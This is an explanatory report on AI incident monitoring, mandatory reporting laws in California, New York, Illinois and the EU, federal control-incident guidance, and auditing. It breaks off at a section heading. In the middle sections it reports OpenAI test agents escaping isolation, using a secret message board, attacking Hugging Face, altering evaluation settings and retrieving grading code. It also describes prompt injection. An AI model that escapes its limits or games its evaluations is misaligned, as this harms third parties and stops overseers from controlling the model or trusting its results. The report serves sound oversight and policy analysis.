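Health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts, and during COVID-19 they sorted outbreaks into phases to decide what to do. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to AI. In its framework, a type of harm starts with no known cases, then occurs rarely. It may expand rapidly and settle at a high level that nobody has managed to reduce. If safeguards work, it becomes common but contained, and eventually rare again. Each phase calls for a different response, from early monitoring to audits and sustained enforcement.

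To test whether news-based records could identify the phase, the researchers looked at self-driving cars, for which California has better data. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers compared these reports with vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, classifying both by the same rules.

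The two records had little in common. The database listed zero to four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between them was 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. They showed the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The database listed no incidents in more than half of the months, while California recorded at least one collision every month.

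Part of this mismatch arises because the database's vehicle incidents include Teslas under human supervision and some crashes outside California. The paper also counts 85 months of overlap between January 2019 and February 2025, a period of 74 months, so at least one of those figures is wrong. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a regulator should not substitute news reports for compulsory ones.

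Abraham and colleagues also used California's mileage figures to calculate incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, this rate appeared to fall while the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat. They take this as a sign that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

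The researchers conclude that experts should decide which phase a harm is in, with the statistics as one input. To show how, they read the database's reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival there in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Their reasoning is plausible, but they already knew the industry's history. A fairer test would be to have experts judge a harm whose later course they did not know.

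Deepfakes show how much the classification depends on such judgement. Nobody knows how many people use deepfake software, so the researchers estimated exposure from the number of users who had starred eight popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Adjusted for exposure and media attention, incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes counted as common but contained. The researchers changed this to common and uncontained because they knew of no measure that had lastingly reduced the risk. They may well be right, but the label then reflects their opinion of existing safeguards, whereas a government might hope to learn from the data how well those safeguards work.

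The right response also depends on who can act. After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber suspended its self-driving operations, and regulators knew which other companies to contact. Nobody can recall deepfake software in a comparable way once thousands of anonymous people have copied it.

### Did legal safeguards leave any trace?

Incident records can also help governments see whether the safeguards they require are working. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz compared incidents with nine provisions on what should happen after an AI system's release. The provisions came from the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and from the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

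The study began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept only incidents from 2020 to 2026. It excluded scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with the provisions, which left 480 incidents. Software then searched the reports for signs of each safeguard. For example, words such as "recall" or "shutdown" suggested that someone had withdrawn the system. Each incident received one of four labels for each provision that applied: compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or insufficient evidence.

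For 77.1% of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after release. Of the incidents serious enough to trigger the Act's reporting duty, 82.9% had no sign of a report. In 57.5% of cases somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, but usually after the harm and under outside pressure. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, and for 92.2% of those the public record had too little information to judge.

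Companies found only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456. Of the incidents that companies found themselves, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues call this their most consequential finding, but they warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that many problems found internally never become public.

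Compliance with the monitoring duty was judged partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident that internal monitoring had caught was likely to count as compliant from the outset. The large gap between the groups is therefore weak evidence that monitoring improves anything else a company does.

The study cannot show that anyone broke the law either. A company may have monitored its system or filed a confidential report without any journalist mentioning it, so the results are better evidence of how little the public can see after an AI system fails. The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so earlier incidents could not have breached it. The Act's monitoring duty also covers only high-risk systems, but the 77.1% figure is a share of all 480 incidents. A lawyer would have to examine the system, the country and the date in each case to find out whether a duty would have applied.

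### What compulsory reporting adds

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim look for lessons in nine safety-critical industries and discuss how compulsory reporting thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. Compulsory thresholds have an advantage over press coverage because companies must report any event that meets the threshold, even if it isn't newsworthy.

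In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has applied such a threshold to automated vehicles since June 2021. Its standing general order covers manufacturers and operators of self-driving vehicles, and of cars whose driver assistance can steer and control speed while a person watches the road. A crash counts if the system was in use within the 30 seconds before it. Since an amendment in June 2025, companies have had five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. Operators of self-driving vehicles must also report many less serious crashes monthly.

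NHTSA's first release of data, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 130 crashes of self-driving vehicles and 392 of cars with driver assistance. Readers can't tell from these numbers which kind is safer, because the order does not require companies to report mileage. Use has also grown a great deal since then. Waymo announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

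Companies can report only the crashes they know about. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla learned mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and only if the car still had a working antenna and a mobile signal. Airbags go off in about 18% of the crashes that police record, so comparing Tesla's reported crashes with those of other manufacturers can be misleading.

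The order lets NHTSA penalize companies that file incomplete reports, a power the AI Incident Database lacks. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and accept closer supervision.

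The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs an older reporting system for medical devices. Manufacturers generally must report within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

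The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, and by mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the reports on about 950 of these devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety. The report forms are better suited to recording a broken pump than a model that gradually becomes less accurate as the patient population changes.

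Manufacturers usually recall a faulty device, which means they correct it or take it off the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. A manufacturer's own tests can also lead to a recall, so these figures do not measure how well the reporting system works.

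Car crashes are easier to report than medical device errors. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a witness, so somebody usually knows it happened. A misread scan or a missed polyp often leaves no sign that anyone could report. A hospital can find misread scans by having specialists recheck a sample, including scans the system marked as normal.

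## Which AI incidents must companies report, and do the duties catch them?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report certain AI incidents, but in most cases only after serious harm. In July 2026, in an early test of these laws, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. California officials said the break-in was not serious enough to require a report under their state's law. Federal agencies have since published a broader definition of an incident, but companies are not required to follow it.

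### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". It defines these developers as companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of this. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

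The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores job applicants. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | EU AI Act: general-purpose models |
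|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| **What counts** | Critical safety incident | Same definition as California | Same definition as California | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reaching a reasonable belief | 72 hours after reaching a reasonable belief | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
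| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **What is published** | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |
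| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

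The states differ most in when the deadline starts. *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. New York's *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Illinois does the same, so a company in either state cannot wait for its own investigation to finish before reporting. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

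None of these deadlines helps if the developer does not notice the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police, and no deadline in the table would have started before then.

California, New York and Illinois require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they can fine only large developers for failing to. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes this limit in California's law, and it also appears in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

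The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. Developers can therefore write one procedure for all three, but if California's definition leaves something out, the other two laws don't cover it either.

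The definition has four parts, and New York repeats it almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026). An event is a critical safety incident only if it involves one of the following:

- **Model weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm results from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.
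- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed. Most of the unintended consequences described so far, including a sycophantic chatbot and a biased health algorithm, fall outside all four categories.

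### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents performed cybersecurity tasks, and the agents were supposed to be isolated. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Those agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

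According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something so it could measure their skills in a closed setting. Hugging Face was not part of the test, so the break-in was an unintended consequence. It was also more than a near miss in the ordinary sense, because the agents entered another company's systems.

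California officials nevertheless said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as the think tank GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake.

### Which words kept it out of California's law

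SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions this kind of behaviour, including cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the catastrophe category also requires harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and nothing suggests that the break-in came close. The loss-of-control category has no such scale but requires death or bodily injury, so an agent could spend weeks inside another company's network without meeting that condition.

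The deception category fits best. A secret message board and altered evaluation settings both look like ways around OpenAI's controls. The exemption for tests might not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive the company. But someone would still have to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about both. The developer also decides first whether an event meets the reporting threshold, and officials may not learn about events it judges to fall below it.

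The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists amendments made to address opponents' concerns. One narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident by limiting certain categories to incidents that result in harm. Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

The New York and Illinois laws would have led to the same result if they had been in force, because they use the same four categories. Their shorter deadlines make no difference when nobody has to report the event. Both states are better placed to notice the problem, because their yearly reports must include any recommended changes to the law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but the statute does not require it to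 review the definition of a critical safety incident.

Companies and members of the public can also report incidents voluntarily through a confidential portal, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). This would let a victim such as Hugging Face alert the state even if the developer stayed silent. But the office only has to review reports from developers, and may ignore those from the public.

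OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026, after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A stronger law would burden OpenAI relatively little if it expected to disclose such incidents anyway, and would bind competitors that might otherwise not disclose theirs.

### Why OpenAI notified the EU

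OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" sets a lower bar than California's. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
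- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition has no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Damage to one company's computers could count if it was serious enough, and so could a leak of personal data that breached people's rights.

The duty for general-purpose models applies here, because OpenAI was not selling a high-risk product such as a hiring tool. The Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as OpenAI did in 2025, agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that includes cyberattacks, within five days.

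This wording is the most likely reason for the notification, though a company may also notify a regulator to be safe. If the wording was the reason, the difference between California and the EU came partly from a code that companies can choose not to sign. The code works as co-regulation because a developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's general duty and show the regulator in some other way that it has done so.

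The high-risk duty will eventually cover harms that the state laws do not. For example, a hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity may breach EU duties on fundamental rights even though nobody is physically hurt. Its developer would then have to report the incident if someone had discovered the discrimination.

The EU rules also have gaps. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. If OpenAI's agents had escaped their test but failed to get into Hugging Face, a developer could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an outside investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

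GovAI also observes that the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI companies, the companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. That list does not include mandatory reports. Companies may have filed some without the public knowing, since all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's first anonymised summary, due in 2027, may give some idea of how many reports the state has received.

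### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

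The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. The guidance covers the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents and is voluntary.

Hoefer explains that the guidance introduces the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine a limit set by its operator. The limit may be a policy, control or security measure, and may serve to confine the agent to its task or to keep people in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

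The guidance separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. The Hugging Face break-in appears to be both, because OpenAI's agents went beyond their limits and Hugging Face's systems were the target.

Attacks in which an outsider manipulates the agent do not count as control incidents. For example, someone might hide instructions on a web page for an agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. After such an attack, the developer needs to protect the agent from hostile text, but after a control incident the developer needs to find out why the agent exceeded its limits without being asked to.

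A "control near miss" is an event that created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. Companies can share information about near misses and incidents with all three agencies. One near miss may seem like chance, but reports from several companies could show that the same type of safeguard keeps failing.

Under the guidance, a company should also preserve the evidence after an incident, use tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what each agent did. It should then look for the root cause, write a report and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. Such records would be especially useful after an event like the break-in, where investigators had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done.

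The federal definition would close much of the gap in the state laws, because it depends on what the agent did rather than on how many people it hurt. But companies still have to decide whether an agent's actions were "significant". The guidance also does not cover harm from products already in use, such as bad advice from a chatbot.

State law could make some of this guidance binding. All three states let a developer meet their reporting duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved as at least roughly equivalent. Once a developer says it will follow the federal standard, breaking that standard also breaks state law. The October guidance might not qualify as it stands, because it would need reporting standards as strict as the state's own. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

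Until then, the public depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Such disclosures can include events far below any legal threshold, but a company that makes them may look more dangerous than one that has had many more incidents and disclosed none.

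### How much should companies have to report?

GovAI published its proposals in September 2026, two months after the break-in. Two of them would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The state laws do not exclude internal use, since their reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident was linked to it. But a model that only a company's own staff can use is unlikely to cause a reportable injury.

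GovAI recommends three measures for after an incident: independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to identify the agent behind an action. Better identification would help victims who, like the Philadelphia police, cannot trace an action to the company behind it.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) also criticises the state laws for requiring a report without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A report to California need only include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use. A developer could provide all of this after its logs were gone, in which case officials would know about the event but might never find out why it happened.

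GovAI also wants developers to plan fixes for the failures they find, and wants someone to check that they carry out these plans and to share the lessons across the industry. Its remaining proposal, a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, addresses a separate problem involving lawsuits.

One good reason to keep mandatory reporting narrow is the number of reports a broad duty could produce. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitoring already produces many alerts that people have to check, and that it may become harder to catch real incidents without overwhelming staff. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a week, and one in 10,000 includes a step that might count as a near miss. The developer would have 1,000 possible reports to assess every week. If it sent them all to a small state office, an important report could easily go unread.

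Reporting also costs money, which matters more to a small developer than to OpenAI. SB 53's opening findings include the aim of not burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. Keeping detailed logs also creates a privacy risk, because the logs may contain users' private conversations.

Detailed incident reports could also do harm if they leaked. An account of how agents escaped a test could help someone repeat the attack, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the aim should be to give the right people timely information that they can act on. That suggests sending different information to different recipients. A company whose network is under attack needs a warning within hours, while people who write safety standards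 can wait for a full analysis.

These arguments are much stronger against urgent reports of every near miss than against reports of events like the Hugging Face break-in. That break-in was unusual, affected another company and led to an investigation anyway, so requiring a report would have added little work. Legislators could require prompt reports when an agent enters an outside system without permission, and periodic summaries of less serious events. NHTSA's reporting rules for automated vehicles already work roughly this way.

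Governments also have to decide who should receive the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* distinguishes between agencies that regulate an industry and those that do not. A regulator can punish a company for hiding an incident, but companies may be more open with an agency that cannot punish them. With three states involved, information reported to one may also not reach the others. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York could lead this because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator.

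### When a candid report becomes evidence

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that the same facts could be just as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep the report short and vague, even if its engineers want to record everything.

The state laws deal with only part of this problem. They exempt reports from public records laws, so journalists and competitors can't use those laws to request copies. But the exemption does not in itself prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its own records, or officials from using what they learn. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every incident report and is also the only official who can sue for penalties under the law. New York's AI office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney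 general. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its safeguards (Holtzclaw, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). Other developers will probably have that lawsuit in mind when they decide how much to write down.

A simple calculation shows why small fines may not be enough. Let *F* be the fine for failing to report and *q* the chance that the state discovers the failure. Let *L* be what the company would lose in a lawsuit, and *d* the increase in its chance of losing if it files a candid report. A company that cared only about these costs would report if

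*q* × *F* > *d* × *L*

Suppose the fine for staying silent is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 50%. The expected cost of silence is then $500,000. If a candid report makes the company one percentage point more likely to lose a $100 million lawsuit, the expected cost of reporting is $1 million, so silence is cheaper. Real companies also have to consider their reputations and the risk that a cover-up will anger a jury. Even so, a larger fine helps only if the state has some chance of discovering what the company left out.

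The usual proposal is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends one because developers may be reluctant to disclose information that increases their legal risk. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay before joining and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

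Aviation has used a similar arrangement for decades. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so it mainly encourages reports of near misses.

If a safe harbour for AI developers were too generous, a company might rush to report a serious failure simply to protect itself, leaving the people it had injured with a weaker case. A narrower rule could bar plaintiffs from using the report but let them obtain the underlying logs and question the engineers. This would reassure the company less, because the logs may be the most damaging evidence. Protection is easiest to justify for near misses, because there is no victim whose claim it would weaken. The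 Hugging Face break-in is a harder case, because Hugging Face could need the protected evidence for its own claim.

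## Who checks what a company says about its own AI system?

An incident report contains only what the company noticed and decided to write down. To check from outside, a government institute can test the model, a regulator can demand documents and answers, or an independent auditor can examine the company's systems and practices. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, quotes the California report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" because tobacco companies distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence.

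### Government testing

The British government founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its staff test advanced models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. They also test how well the models' safeguards withstand attacks. The institute is not a regulator, so it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

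In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that only selected organisations would get it. AISI tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network and published the result within days of the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This gave anyone who suspected the announcement was advertising some evidence for Anthropic's claim. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

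The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It also relies on agreements with developers for early access. In 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, and OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. This suggests that a tester with no legal powers can get flaws fixed quickly when the company is willing to cooperate.

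CAISI did not need anyone's cooperation for its best-known published evaluation. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI downloaded several models and ran them on its own servers. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American frontier models it tested to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The DeepSeek models were already public by then. CAISI also had a stake in the result, because its mission includes representing American interests abroad and the evaluation compared Chinese products with American ones. But other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the tests on DeepSeek's models.

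### The 30-day review window

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models early. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

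A draft in May allowed the window to last up to 90 days, but some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the 30-day review window is a maximum. A developer can give testers a week or no time at all, and can release the model before they finish. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or approval. If testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, they can warn the developer and help hospitals prepare, but the order gives them no power to block the release.

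Companies may still feel pressure to take part. Tech Times suggests that cooperation could give a developer credibility with customers such as banks and operators of critical infrastructure. That seems plausible for a company that sells to them, but less so for one that gives its model away.

Even if every developer took part, the window would cover only hacking ability, so a model that flatters users or gives dangerous medical advice could go through without anyone checking for those problems. The order does not require the government to publish its findings, and a classified benchmark makes publication less likely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing, and a review that begins shortly before release may come too late for an incident like that.

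### Compulsory demands for information

Regulators can sometimes compel a company to hand over information it would rather keep private. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and written answers. It also expects companies to have evidence for the factual claims in their advertising.

In one completed case, the FTC examined whether DoNotPay had evidence that its subscription chatbot, which it called "the world's first robot lawyer", could do a lawyer's work. The FTC alleged in its September 2024 complaint that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's, and had not hired any lawyers. The final order, issued in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop making such claims without evidence.

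A customer could have noticed a bad legal letter, but not that nobody had ever tested the product. Investigators established this only after people had been paying for the service for years.

The FTC can also question a whole industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, what they do with personal information from conversations, and how they make money from users' engagement, which outside testing could not reveal.

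Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used a similar power in March 2024 to send legal notices to six technology companies. The notices asked what the companies were doing about terrorist and violent extremist material, including material made with AI. Google said that from April 2023 to February 2024 it received 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or extremist content made with its chatbot Gemini, and 86 of suspected AI-generated child abuse material. Google was using software that recognises copies of known child abuse images, but was not using it for extremist material made with Gemini.

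Most of this was deliberate misuse, but the answers also showed where a safeguard was missing. They gave little indication of how common the problem was, because the 258 reports were complaints that Google had not necessarily confirmed, and there were no usage figures to compare them with.

The commissioner published the answers in March 2025, a year after sending the notices. Telegram replied about 160 days late, and the commissioner fined it A$957,780. A fine can punish a late answer, but the answer may no longer be useful if the product has changed in the meantime.

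The EU's AI Office has wider powers over general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine developers for refusing access or giving misleading answers. Without the developer's agreement, AISI and CAISI can do none of this except test models that are already public.

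### California's two audit laws

Governments can also leave the checking to private auditors and regulate the auditors. California enacted two laws of this kind in September 2026. SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates a category of state-recognised auditors called independent verification organisations. To be recognised, an auditor must apply to the state's Government Operations Agency and show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency can suspend or end recognition for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

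The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. It gives companies one incentive to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company could therefore cite an audit as evidence of care, but the audit would not make it immune from liability.

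The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who tests a model only for dangers that no state law addresses may not have to register.

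Neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Some developers have promised audits in an accord with the White House. State officials have proposed making audits compulsory (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The two laws also take time to implement. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) moved the deadline for SB 813's criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the register from January 2029 to December 2027. It did not change when unregistered audits become illegal.

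### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under SB 813, the company being assessed can choose and pay the verifier. The fee must be a reasonable market rate, and no part of it may depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or having a financial interest that would impair their independence. People who had a significant role in the matter under audit must also wait 12 months after leaving the company before helping to audit it.

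These rules prevent a company from buying one favourable report, but an auditor may want to be hired again next year. Suppose the fee is $2 million a year, and a harsh report lowers the chance of another contract from 90% to 60%. The auditor then loses $600,000 in expected income from next year alone, even though the current fee does not depend on the result.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this kind of pressure matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely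 that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI system is harder than measuring pollution, so its auditor probably has more room to be lenient.

California adopted the ban on fees that depend on results but left the choice of auditor with the company. The legislature also weakened AB 1405 before passing it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on it.

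Independent auditors are of little use if they aren't competent. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that SB 813 does not require auditors to have minimum experience or a recognised accreditation. The state could still add such requirements through its criteria. The group would rather have companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems, which costs less but again leaves companies judging themselves.

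### What an auditor needs to see

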